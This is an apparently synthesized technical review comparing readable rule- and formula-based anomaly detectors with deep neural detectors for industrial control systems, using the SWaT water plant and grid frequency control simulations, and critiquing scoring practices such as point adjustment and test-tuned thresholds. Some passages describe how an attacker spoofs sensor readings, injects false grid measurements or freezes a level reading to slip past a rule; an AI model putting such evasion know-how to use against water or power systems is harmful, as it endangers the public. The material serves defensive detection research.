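# Explainable and deep learning anomaly detectors for industrial control systems, compared on water treatment and grid frequency control

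## Industrial control, the two test systems and the two kinds of detector

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as a water plant or a power grid. The sensors measure the process, and the actuators, such as pumps and valves, change it. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and commands the actuators. An anomaly detector monitors these readings and commands and raises an alarm when they depart from normal operation. Some detectors check rules or formulas that an engineer can read. Others are deep neural networks, which learn normal behaviour from recordings and output a score. Researchers have compared the two kinds on a small water treatment plant in Singapore and on simulations of the control loop that holds a power grid at its set frequency. The main question in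 those comparisons is whether the readable detectors miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than the neural networks.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned of a significant increase in attacks on the PLCs of water utilities. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the agency's count for that month, and *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (WaterISAC, 2026) lists boil-water notices among the results. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), that warning was about break-ins and stolen data and did not mention tampering with a physical process.

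### One tank, one control loop

The Singapore plant is called SWaT, for Secure Water Treatment. Its first tank has a very simple control loop, which Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues use as their running example in *GeCos Replacing Experts*. Raw water enters through a motorised valve, MV101, and a flow meter, FIT101, measures the inflow rate. A level meter, LIT101, measures the water level. A pump, P101, sends water to the next stage (P102 is its backup), and another flow meter, FIT201, measures the outflow rate.

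The PLC repeatedly reads LIT101, opens MV101 when the level is low, and switches the valve and the pumps so that the tank neither runs dry nor overflows. Engineers call this a loop because the valve changes the level, the level changes the next reading, and that reading determines the next command.

Whatever the PLC does, the water has to add up. If A is the area of the tank's floor, the level changes at the rate

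d(LIT101)/dt = (FIT101 − FIT201) / A

Suppose, in round numbers, that A is 1.5 square metres, the inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour, and the pump is off. The level then rises by 2.5/1.5 = 1.67 metres an hour, or about 28 millimetres a minute. An attacker who falsifies one of the three readings breaks this balance and has to falsify another to restore it.

The letters in each tag give the type of device, and the first digit gives the stage of the plant. FIT201 is in stage 2, for example, although it measures the outflow of the stage 1 tank.

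| Letters | Device | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | Flow meter | FIT101, inflow to the raw water tank |
| LIT | Level meter | LIT301, level of the tank that feeds the ultrafiltration membranes |
| DPIT | Differential pressure meter | DPIT301, whose reading controls the flushing of those membranes |
| AIT | Chemical analyser | AIT202, acidity (pH) |
| MV | Motorised valve | MV101, inlet of the raw water tank |
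| P | Pump | P205, which doses sodium hypochlorite |

### The SWaT plant and its recorded attacks

iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a description by the research centre that built the plant, gives its commissioning date as March 2015 and its capacity as about 19 litres a minute. The equipment is industrial. Each stage has its own PLC, a supervisory (SCADA) workstation oversees all six, and a database called the historian logs the readings. Stage 1 stores the raw water, stage 2 doses it with chemicals, stage 3 filters it through ultrafiltration membranes, and stage 4 removes the chlorine with ultraviolet light. Stage 5 is reverse osmosis. Stage 6 stores the product and uses the reject water from stage 5 to flush the stage 3 membranes.

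The standard recordings begin on 22 December 2015. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, started the plant with every tank empty, ran it day and night for 11 days, and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, 946,722 samples in all. The first tank needed about five hours to reach its working level, and the tanks in stages 3 and 4 needed about six. The team ran the plant without attacks for seven days, then attacked it 36 times over the remaining four by intercepting packets between the SCADA workstation and the PLCs and changing their values. They assumed, without testing, that an attacker could get that far. The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Twenty-six of them hit a single sensor or actuator, and the other ten hit several, six of those across more than one stage.

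In one attack, the team held LIT101 at 700 millimetres for twelve minutes with pump P101 shut off, to try to overflow the first tank. In another, they raised LIT301 to a false 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The PLC responded to the false high reading by running the pump, and the real level fell below its low mark. A longer attack would have emptied the tank and could have caused the pump to fail. After the LIT101 attack, the readings took nearly two hours to settle. This complicates scoring a detector, because the "attack" label ends when the attacker stops, so an alarm during the recovery can count as false.

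Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, train on 495,000 samples from these recordings and test on 449,919, of which about 12.14% fall inside an attack. At one sample a second, that is about 5.7 days of training data and 5.2 days of test data, including some 15 hours of attack. These lengths do not quite match the usual description of seven days of normal operation and four with attacks. iTrust lists 41 attacks on its page for the data, whereas Goh, Wolsing, Zhou and their colleagues all count 36.

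### Holding a power grid at its frequency

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next, and the frequency of the alternating current shows whether it does. The large generators spin in step with the grid. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls below 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. When generation exceeds demand, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Grid frequency control is the loop that corrects these changes by raising or lowering the output of chosen generators. Researchers call it load frequency control (LFC) or automatic generation control (AGC).

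Large grids consist of control areas, with tie-lines between them that carry agreed amounts of power. The controller therefore has two things to keep right, the frequency and the exchange with the neighbours. Saber, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Glass-Box Deep Learning for FDIA Detection in Nonlinear Automatic Generation Control*, give the standard formula that combines them, the area control error:

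ACE = ΔP_tie + B·Δf

Here ΔP_tie is the actual minus the scheduled flow over the tie-lines, with exports counted as positive, Δf is the actual minus the set frequency, and B, the frequency bias factor, converts hertz into megawatts. For example, if B is 400 megawatts per hertz, an area that should export 200 megawatts exports only 150, and the frequency is 49.9 hertz instead of 50, then ACE = −50 + 400 × (−0.1) = −90. The area is 90 megawatts short, and the controller raises generation until the error returns to zero.

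If the shortage is instead in the neighbouring area, the frequency is again 49.9 Hz, but this area exports 40 megawatts more than scheduled because its generators have already responded to the dip. The error is 40 − 40 = 0, so the controller correctly leaves the neighbouring area to make up the shortage.

The controller relies on measurements sent over communication links, where an attacker can alter them. If an attacker replaces the 49.9 in the 90-megawatt example with 50.0, the calculated error is −50 and the controller leaves 40 megawatts of the shortage uncorrected. In this kind of attack, called false data injection, false measurements replace true ones before they reach the controller.

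Something still has to turn an error into a command. In the simulation of Zhou and colleagues it is a PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

command = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the current error e. The integral term adds up past error, so even a small error produces a growing correction if it persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. With K_P = 2 and K_I = 0.5, an error that stays at 0.1 for ten seconds gives a proportional term of 0.2 throughout, an integral term that reaches 0.5 by the end, and a derivative term of zero.

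The grid evidence comes from simulations, whereas SWaT is a physical plant. Zhou and colleagues modelled the power system of Great Britain and generated 180,000 points for training and 182,500 for testing, with 39.6% of the test points under attack. Saber and colleagues simulated two connected areas, including complications such as the governor dead band, a range of small frequency deviations to which generators do not respond.

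Researchers who build a simulation write its controller themselves, so they can compare a recovered formula with the true one. However, noise, wear and late readings appear in a simulation only if someone programs them. On SWaT, Zhou and colleagues recovered a correct relation between valve MV101 and flow meter FIT101, but it still raised false alarms because some of the plant's readings updated late.

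### Readable detectors and deep detectors

Many detectors of both kinds predict a value and then check the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values. A formula-based detector makes its prediction with an explicit equation. For the first tank, with the inlet open and the pump off, the water balance predicts a rise of 28 millimetres over a minute. If LIT101 stays frozen at 700 millimetres, the residual after that minute is 28 millimetres, which raises an alarm if the threshold is, say, 10 millimetres.

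Other readable detectors check invariants, which are conditions on sensor and actuator values that always hold in normal operation. In a simple example from Wolsing and colleagues, FIT101 must show more than some minimum flow whenever MV101 is open. The detector only checks whether this condition holds, so it doesn't need to forecast anything.

Wolsing and colleagues divide detectors into those that learn from data and those that rely on an expert's description of the plant. They criticise most learned systems for raising alarms that are hard to understand, and expert systems for taking too much labour. Their own detector, GeCo, fits short equations to the plant's logs, so engineers can read the equations without having to write them by hand.

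A deep detector uses a neural network in place of the equation. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of earlier work, describes how one is built and used. The designer collects a large amount of data and trains the network on it, adjusting the network to reduce the error in its output. The trained network then receives live data, and a large error signals an anomaly. This can be a prediction error, when the network forecasts the next readings, or a reconstruction error, when it compresses the current readings into a few numbers and rebuilds them. Designers hope that a network trained on normal readings will rebuild abnormal ones badly.

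The designer of such a network needs to know very little about hydraulics, which is much of its appeal. But its output may be a single score for the whole plant, computed with thousands of fitted weights.

The two families overlap. Saber and colleagues train a neural network and then extract a formula from it, and either one can serve as the detector. They train on simulated attacks, while GeCo and many of the deep detectors are trained only on normal operation. This difference matters as much as readability when comparing scores, because attacks are easier to detect if the detector was trained on similar ones.

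Papers usually score both kinds of detector on precision, recall and F1, calculated over the individual moments of a test recording. Precision is the share of flagged time that falls within attacks. Recall is the share of attack time that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low. For example, if a recording contains 1,000 seconds of attack and a detector flags 900 seconds, 720 of them during attacks, precision is 720/900 = 0.80, recall is 720/1,000 = 0.72, and F1 is 0.76.

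The same F1 can mean different things on different datasets. A detector that always raises an alarm has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of time under attack. Its F1 is about 0.22 on SWaT and 0.57 on the full grid test set of Zhou and colleagues, so an F1 of 0.6 is a fair result on the water plant but little better than constant alarms on the simulated grid. Long attacks also dominate the score, because a one-hour attack counts as much as twelve five-minute ones. Some papers make the scoring more lenient through point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags any moment of it.

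### Three meanings of "explainable"

Wolsing, Zhou, Saber and their colleagues all offer detectors that operators can understand, but "understand" can mean different things. In the plainest sense, a person can read the model before anything has gone wrong. An engineer can check the tank balance against the plant drawings and correct it if it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure readability partly by counting and weighting the symbols in a formula, because they consider simpler formulas easier to understand. This is a reasonable but limited measure. One of the rules they recovered from SWaT, for the dosing pump P205, contains the cube of a pH reading multiplied by a flow rate, which is easy to compute but whose chemical meaning is much less obvious.

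"Explainable" can also mean that an alarm points to a component, which a detector can do without a readable model. Attribution methods try to do this for neural networks by calculating, after an alarm, how much each input contributed to the score. A readable rule may not identify the component. If valve MV101 reports open and flow meter FIT101 shows no flow, the broken rule can't distinguish between a jammed valve, a failed meter and an attacker faking either reading.

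Wolsing and colleagues' worked example includes a mild case of this. An attack on the pressure meter DPIT301 triggered alarms from GeCo's equations for that meter and for LIT401, a level meter further along. The alarms narrowed the search to a small part of the plant, but an operator would still have to compare the measured and predicted curves to identify the pressure meter as the target.

To find out whether operators could use GeCo's alarms well, Wolsing and colleagues interviewed six people with industrial experience, from fields including energy and car making, and showed each of them four alarms from the first tank. Three alarms came from attacks and one was false. The participants misread only one of the 18 attack cases, and all of them proposed sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level. They did less well on the false alarm, which three people recognised, while two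 others said only that they could find no attack. The results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts, used one of the simplest parts of the plant, and did not show anybody a deep detector's alarms for comparison.

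## How detectors are scored on recorded attacks

Researchers call the F1 defined above point-wise F1 because it compares alarms with attack labels one moment at a time. It does not depend on which attacks the flagged moments belong to, so one very long attack can dominate the score.

One attack in SWaT is far longer than the rest. Goh and colleagues describe attacks of up to an hour, but Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found an event of about 35,000 seconds in the labels, nearly ten hours, against a median of 450 seconds. They also call it the easiest to detect. It makes up roughly 64% of the attack time in the test recording, so a detector that flagged all of it and nothing else would still have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78.

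### Point adjustment

Point adjustment counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them, and it leaves false alarms unchanged. The argument that one alert is enough to make an operator act is reasonable, but the rule counts one correctly flagged second as hundreds or thousands of correct seconds.

Take a recording of 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, with twelve attacks of 1,000 seconds each, so that attacks fill 12% of it. A detector ignores the sensors and raises an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds. On average it flags 1,000 seconds, of which 120 fall inside attacks and 880 outside. Its point-wise scores are:

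precision = 120 / 1,000 = 0.12

recall = 120 / 12,000 = 0.01

F1 = 2 × 0.12 × 0.01 / (0.12 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02

The chance that a given attack passes without a single alarm is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. The detector therefore almost certainly hits all twelve attacks at least once, and point adjustment credits it with all 12,000 attack seconds:

precision = 12,000 / (12,000 + 880) = 0.93

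recall ≈ 1

F1 = 2 × 0.93 × 1 / (0.93 + 1) ≈ 0.96

This only works with long attacks. If the same 12,000 seconds of attack were split into 120 attacks of 100 seconds each, the detector would miss 37% of them (0.99 to the power 100), and its adjusted F1 would fall to about 0.74.

### Counting attacks and alarms

A more direct approach is to measure the share of attacks detected and count the separate false alarms, meaning unbroken stretches of alarm that touch no attack. The random detector finds all twelve attacks but raises about 870 false alarms, roughly one every two minutes. An operator can see at once from the false alarm count that the detector is useless. Some researchers ignore alarms within 60 seconds of an attack, because the plant may still be recovering.

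However, the count of false alarms misses an alarm that never stops, because such an alarm is a single stretch that overlaps every attack. Sehili and Zhang correct for this by multiplying precision, counted in events, by one minus the share of normal time flagged. Neither count measures how quickly the detector reacted. *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluations in industrial intrusion detection, describes a separate measure for this, the delay between the start of an attack and the first alarm.

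In 2022, Hwang and colleagues introduced eTaP, eTaR and eTaF1, which are time-aware versions of precision, recall and F1, and published code for them as eTaPR. According to the documentation of faster-etapr, another implementation, an attack counts as detected only if valid alarms cover at least a share θ_r of it, and an alarm is valid only if at least a share θ_p of it falls inside detected attacks. The user chooses both thresholds.

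For eTaR, each detected attack scores (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of the attack that valid alarms cover, and a missed attack scores zero. eTaR is the unweighted average over attacks, so a five-minute attack counts as much as the ten-hour one. For eTaP, each valid alarm scores (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of the alarm that lies inside attacks. This average weights each alarm by the square root of its length, so an hour-long false alarm counts 60 times as much as a one-second one instead of 3,600 times. eTaF1 is the harmonic mean of eTaR and eTaP.

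Suppose an alarm starts 200 seconds into a 1,000-second attack and stops 200 seconds after the attack ends. The alarm covers 80% of the attack, and 80% of the alarm falls within the attack, so the attack and the alarm each score 0.9. The random detector covers about 1% of each attack, which is below the θ_r threshold of 0.1 (10%), so none of the attacks count as detected and its time-aware scores are zero.

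These scores favour a detector that finds many different attacks with alarms long enough for an operator to recognise. However, *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that small improvements in detection can leave the score unchanged. With θ_r at 0.1, for example, flagging one second of a twenty-second attack scores the same as flagging none. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, argue that existing scores in general still penalise false alarms too lightly.

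### Random scores and an untrained network

The random detector is more than a thought experiment. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, compared seven published deep detectors with three scores that involve no learning. The first was a random number for each moment. The second was the overall size of the readings in a window of 120 samples. The third was the reconstruction error of a small neural network with random weights, which the researchers never trained. For the published detectors they used the best reported results, and ran the code themselves where they found none. On SWaT the scores were:

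| Method | Point-adjusted F1 | Point-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 |
| MSCRED | 0.868 | 0.662 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| DAGMM | 0.853 | 0.550 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.805 | 0.775 |

With point adjustment, the random score beat all seven networks. Without it, the random score fell to the F1 of a constant alarm, but the untrained network still beat every network except USAD and GDN, which did better by 0.002 and 0.021. An untrained network can score this well because its output is close to zero, so its error is about the size of the readings, and an attack that sharply increases a reading also increases the error. Many of the point-wise scores are also close to 0.78, the score a detector would get by flagging only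 the ten-hour attack.

Point adjustment also changes how detectors rank. Among the methods with both scores on SWaT, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between adjusted and point-wise F1, so methods with higher adjusted scores tended to have lower point-wise ones. The sample is small and includes their three baselines. They proposed a compromise that applies the adjustment to an attack only if the detector has flagged more than K% of it. Averaged over all values of K, a trained network reached 0.88 and the random score reached 0.41.

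Sehili and Zhang then found that a published network, Anomaly Transformer, behaved much like the random detector. It reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.97 on SWaT by flagging 4,097 seconds. Of these, 473 were inside attacks, a precision of 11.5%, which is slightly below the share of the recording under attack. The network detected all 35 attacks in Sehili and Zhang's version of the labels, but it raised an alarm about every 110 seconds.

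### Principal components against deep networks

Sehili and Zhang also tested principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method much older than these networks. PCA finds the directions in which normal readings vary most. The detector projects each new reading onto those directions and subtracts the result to get the residual. For example, if two flow meters on one pipe always agree, their normal readings lie on a diagonal line. A reading of 2.5 on one and 0 on the other projects to 1.25 on both, which leaves a residual of 1.25 in size for each meter. The residuals show that the meters disagree, but not which one is wrong.

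On SWaT, PCA scored a point-wise F1 of 0.810, and GDN, a network that predicts each sensor's readings from those of related sensors, scored 0.821. PCA detected 15 of the 35 attacks with four separate false alarms, while GDN detected 11 with none. Both missed more than half the attacks despite an F1 above 0.8. Which detector is better depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper from the ICML conference, ran a wider comparison. Besides point-wise F1 they used a range-based F1, which averages coverage over attacks and over alarms and lowers the credit when several alarms hit the same attack. Their main SWaT results include:

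| Method | Point-wise F1 | Range-based F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| Small graph and recurrent network | 0.829 | 0.532 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Distance to the nearest normal reading | 0.782 | 0.372 |
| Size of the readings | 0.782 | 0.366 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.331 |

PCA beat the best published network by 0.023 on point-wise F1 and by 0.149 on the range-based score. The first gap is too small to mean much, because Sarfraz and colleagues gave each method the error rescaling that suited it best, and the choice of rescaling alone moved PCA between 0.756 and 0.833 and GDN between 0.685 and 0.810. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises all thresholds instead of the best one, PCA scored 0.744, slightly below GDN at 0.762 and TranAD at 0.764. The safer conclusion is that PCA matched the networks point by point and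 covered the individual attacks better.

Linear models trained to imitate the networks' outputs scored almost the same as the networks. The copy of GDN scored 0.808, against 0.810 for the original, and the copy of TranAD scored 0.800, against 0.799. So a linear function was enough to separate SWaT's attacks from normal operation about as well as these networks did. This doesn't show that readable detectors are equally good, because a simple detector can still be hard to read. PCA's residuals, for example, mix 51 sensors along 30 fitted directions.

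### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most of the networks in those experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have partly changed the result. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors on SWaT. A nearest-neighbour method scored a point-wise F1 of 0.783 and an eTaF1 of 0.381. FuSAGNet, a graph network, scored 0.854 and 0.662, and the paper's own network, STAGER, scored 0.873 and 0.715. FuSAGNet and STAGER lead the nearest-neighbour method by much more on eTaF1, the time-aware score, where the ten-hour attack no longer dominates. DeepSVDD, an older network, scored 0.730 on point-wise F1 but only 0.092 on eTaF1.

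In the same benchmark, a network called MtsCID scored 0.014 point-wise and 0.842 after point adjustment, almost level with the nearest-neighbour method's 0.846.

Lee and colleagues did not include PCA or linear regression, but linear models did well in another recent test. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, predicted each reading as a weighted sum of past readings, with weights fitted by least squares. On SWaT this scored 0.971 with point adjustment, and the best of six deep detectors scored 0.931. Random anomaly scores can reach 0.969, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself. A stricter version of the rule gives credit only if the first alarm comes within five time steps of the start of the attack. The random detector in the earlier example would do that for about one attack in twenty. Under this rule, least squares scored 0.819, a variant with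 fewer free parameters scored 0.865, and the best network, CATCH, scored 0.767. When Yugay and colleagues kept the time limit but counted each attack as one event, least squares fell to 0.155 and CATCH to 0.047.

Recent networks therefore clearly beat a nearest-neighbour baseline, but neither study compared the strongest of them with a good linear model on time-aware scores. Weak baselines also remain common. *CAAD* (2026) excludes methods that rely on point adjustment from its comparison. Its own network scores an F1 of 0.952 on 30 of SWaT's 51 sensors, and the best of the other detectors scores 0.324. Kim and colleagues' untrained network scores far higher than that, 0.789, on the full set.

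### Choosing the threshold

A detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, and every F1 in the two tables above uses the threshold that gave the best result on the test recording. Researchers try many thresholds, compare each set of alarms with the attack labels, and keep the best. An operator can't do this because the attacks have not happened yet. Each F1 is therefore an upper bound on what the detector could achieve on that recording with a single fixed threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues say they were not content with this practice but followed it to match earlier papers. Comparisons are also unfair when one detector gets its threshold from normal data and another gets the best threshold for the test data, because the second has an advantage unrelated to its model.

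*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sets the threshold using the first half of the attack recording and tests on the second half. The test labels therefore don't influence the threshold, but the method still requires recorded attacks on the same plant, which few operators have.

The realistic alternative is to set the threshold from normal training data, for instance at the 99th percentile of the training scores. If the plant keeps behaving as it did in training, this threshold flags about 1% of normal time, or 14 minutes a day. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWaT with five detectors in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. They used the same score for all five, which measures how far a detector's residuals lie from their normal pattern. The threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal test time, about 19 hours a day, for four deep detectors,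 and 1.3% for GeCo, the detector built from short equations.

The deep detectors' residuals still contained useful information. For GDN, a randomly chosen attack moment scored higher than a randomly chosen normal moment 81% of the time. But normal scores had drifted so far above their training level that the old threshold was useless. Shi and colleagues replaced each detector's usual alarm rule with their own score, so the 80% figure does not measure the detectors as published. The problem also depends on the plant and the score. On HAI, another industrial testbed, GDN's usual kind of score flagged 0.51% of normal time, close to the 0.5% its threshold was meant to flag.

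An operator can recalculate the threshold from recent scores so that it adjusts as the plant's behavior changes. With this change, NSIBF, one of the four networks, flagged 3.3% of normal time and 71.1% of attack time. GDN improved less, flagging 10.4% of normal time and 16.4% of attack time. However, a long attack can enter the recent data and start to look normal. This happened with the ten-hour attack when Shi and colleagues ranked each score against those from the previous 12 hours, and three of the four networks became much worse at separating attacks from normal operation. With that attack left out of the evaluation, the same ranking made them slightly better.

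## Rules written by engineers or mined from plant logs

A rule about valves and flows also has a threshold, but an engineer can usually choose it from the plant's design, without recorded anomaly scores. In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, Adepu and Mathur (2016) began with a single rule derived from one part of SWaT. They programmed it into the controller there and launched stealthy attacks meant to overflow a tank or cut production. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the same two researchers derived 23 rules relating SWaT's sensors and actuators. The PLCs check such rules while running the plant, and any broken rule raises an alarm.

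### How an attack breaks a rule

One hand-written rule for the first tank is

MV101 open ⇒ FIT101 > 0.1

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". Flow is in cubic metres an hour. The open pipe normally carries far more than 0.1, so noise doesn't break the rule. An attacker who closes the valve but still reports it as open breaks the rule, because FIT101 drops to zero. Replacing the FIT101 reading with zero also breaks it.

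If the attacker instead forces the valve open when the tank is nearly full, water does flow, so the rule still holds even though the tank can overflow. Another rule covers this case by requiring MV101 to be closed when LIT101 is above 810 millimetres. The attacker can evade that rule by also freezing the LIT101 reading at 700 millimetres.

The tank's water balance catches the frozen reading. To serve as an invariant, it needs a tolerance ε for noise:

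|ΔLIT101 − (FIT101 − FIT201)·Δt/A| ≤ ε

Here ΔLIT101 is the change in level over a short interval Δt. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, fitted balances of this form to SWaT's normal recording over five-second intervals. They set ε at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residual in normal operation. In one recorded attack, the attacker lowered the LIT301 reading by 1 millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. The reading fell 5 millimetres in each interval when it should have risen, which violated the balance.

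A balance cannot detect an attacker who forces MV101 open without falsifying any readings, because the level then rises exactly as expected from the flows. A detector therefore needs rules about commands to catch wrong commands, as well as balances to catch false readings.

### What 33 expert rules detected

To compare GeCo with expert rules, Wolsing and colleagues gathered 63 hand-written rules for SWaT from six publications and a list by the dataset's creators. They dropped 16 for raising many false alerts and 14 as duplicates. The remaining 33 had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.692 and an F1 of 0.790. Over the whole attack recording, they raised three separate false alarms but detected only 19 of the 36 attacks (52.8%).

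The rules have high precision partly because each one describes something that the pipes or the PLC's program enforce, so normal operation should rarely break it. Selection also helped, by removing the quarter of the experts' rules for this plant that were too noisy to use. That share suggests that a new set of expert rules would need testing against real logs before anyone relied on it.

Coverage is low partly because much of the plant has no rules. None of the 33 rules mentions the pressure meter DPIT301, for example, or any flow or pressure meter in the reverse osmosis stage. None compares the change in a tank's level with its inflow and outflow either, so an attacker can move a level reading within its normal range without directly breaking a rule about that level. F1 doesn't reflect these gaps well, since a detector that flagged only SWaT's ten-hour attack would score 0.78, almost as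 high as the expert rules. On eTaF1, the expert rules score only 0.416.

Some attacks also do nothing that a rule about the physical process could detect. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a live test on SWaT in which expert rules inside the PLCs detected 10 of 18 attacks immediately. Six of the eight missed attacks caused no disturbance in the process while the researchers were watching. The other two exposed gaps in the rules. One changed a valve used for flushing the membranes, a process the rules left out, and the other concerned the water's chemistry, for which there were no rules.

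A complete model of the plant would close such gaps, but it is much harder to write than a list of rules because it has to predict the behaviour of every tank, pump and chemical dose at every moment. To write the MV101 rule, an engineer only has to know that a meter sits behind a valve. Wolsing and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Jingyi Wang and others, report that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a complete model for SWaT and failed.

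### Mining rules from a recording

The alternative is to let a computer find the rules in the plant's logs. Shops first used this technique, association rule mining, to find products that customers buy together. The survey *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) traces its use on SWaT from rules about pairs of devices to rules that span the whole plant. Later studies most often compare against the version that Feng, Palleti and colleagues developed in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (2019).

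The method first turns every reading into predicates, statements that are either true or false at a given second. For actuators, these are states such as "the pump is on" and "the pump is off". For sensors, the method calculates the change from one second to the next and sorts the changes into groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The changes in LIT101 might form one group near +0.5 millimetres a second while the tank fills, one near zero, and one near −0.5 while it drains. "The change in LIT101 belongs to the filling group" is then a predicate.

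The method also looks for sensor values at which actuators switch. If MV101 always opens when LIT101 is within a few millimetres of 500, the method adds two predicates, one for a level below that band and one for a level above it. Because a switch can depend on several sensors at once, the method fits a linear formula to the readings taken when the actuator switches and keeps the formula only if it is accurate for every switch. Feng and colleagues obtained 195 predicates on SWaT: 48 for actuator states, 77 for changes and 70 for switching points.

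This conversion is a general weakness of rule mining, because a badly placed boundary can hide an attack or cause false alarms. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University count it among three reasons such detectors fall short in practice, according to *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* (Help Net Security, 2026).

Once the predicates exist, each second of the log becomes a list of the ones that are true. The support of a set of predicates is the share of seconds at which all of them hold. The mining algorithm searches for sets with high support and splits each into a left side X and a right side Y. It keeps X ⇒ Y as a rule only if

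support(X and Y) / support(X) = 1

so that Y was true at every second at which X was true.

A perfect record can still be a coincidence if X occurred for only a few seconds. Feng and colleagues therefore also require

support(X and Y) > max(γ·s, θ)

where s is the support of the rarest predicate in the rule, and γ and θ are settings. Take γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.32. If a pump runs 40% of the time, a rule containing "pump on" must have a support above 36%. If it runs only 20% of the time, "pump on" can't appear in any rule. Lowering θ to 0.08 lets it in, provided the rule's support exceeds 18%.

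Feng and colleagues mined rules from the first five normal days, then chose the γ and θ that gave the most rules without flagging more than a set share of the other two days. A limit of 0.01% gave 5,805 rules, with θ at 0.32, and a limit of 0.1% gave 17,737, with θ at 0.08. During detection, the detector raises an alarm if any rule is broken. A rule is broken at any second when everything on its left side is true and something on its right side is false.

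Feng and colleagues compared the mined rules with 38 rules from SWaT's design and with a neural network that predicted the next sensor readings. They counted an attack as detected if the share of its duration that was flagged was more than k times the share of normal time that was flagged.

| Detector | Attack time flagged | Normal time flagged | Attacks detected, k = 1 | Attacks detected, k = 5 |
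|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 design rules | 75.9% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Neural network, 0.1% limit | 62.1% | 0.57% | 11 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| 5,805 mined rules | 70.9% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| 17,737 mined rules | 78.8% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

This test is very lenient at k = 1. The larger rule set flags 0.12% of normal time, so one flagged second is enough to count an attack of 450 seconds, the median length, as detected. A detector that flagged 0.12% of seconds at random would detect such an attack 42% of the time. At k = 5, detection requires three flagged seconds, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, and the larger set still detects 31 attacks. So most of these detections are real, though some may be only a few seconds long.

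The neural network did worse than the rules, and its false alarms were harder to control. With its threshold, it kept false alarms within the 0.1% limit on the two normal days but flagged 0.57% of normal time once the attack recording began. The mined rules stayed close to their limit.

Feng and colleagues give three reasons why mined rules outperform design rules. First, mining produces far more rules, so an attack is more likely to break at least one. Second, about 65% of the rules mined from SWaT connect stages that aren't neighbours, while engineers mostly write rules within a stage or between adjacent ones. Third, mining adjusts the rules' boundaries to real sensor noise. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, a design rule that required a valve to be closed whenever a tank reading was below 60 caused 55 false positives. The mined version, with a boundary of about 59.04, caused none.

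### The re-run, and TABOR

When Wolsing and colleagues ran a reimplementation of Feng's method on the same SWaT attacks, it detected 31 of 36, close to the original 33, but recall fell from 0.788 to 0.691. Wolsing and colleagues also counted separate false alarms, which Feng and colleagues had not done, and found 182.

| Detector, as run by Wolsing and colleagues | Precision | Recall | F1 | eTaF1 | Attacks detected | Separate false alarms |
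|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 expert rules | 0.921 | 0.692 | 0.790 | 0.416 | 19 of 36 | 3 |
| Mined rules | 0.973 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.386 | 31 of 36 | 182 |
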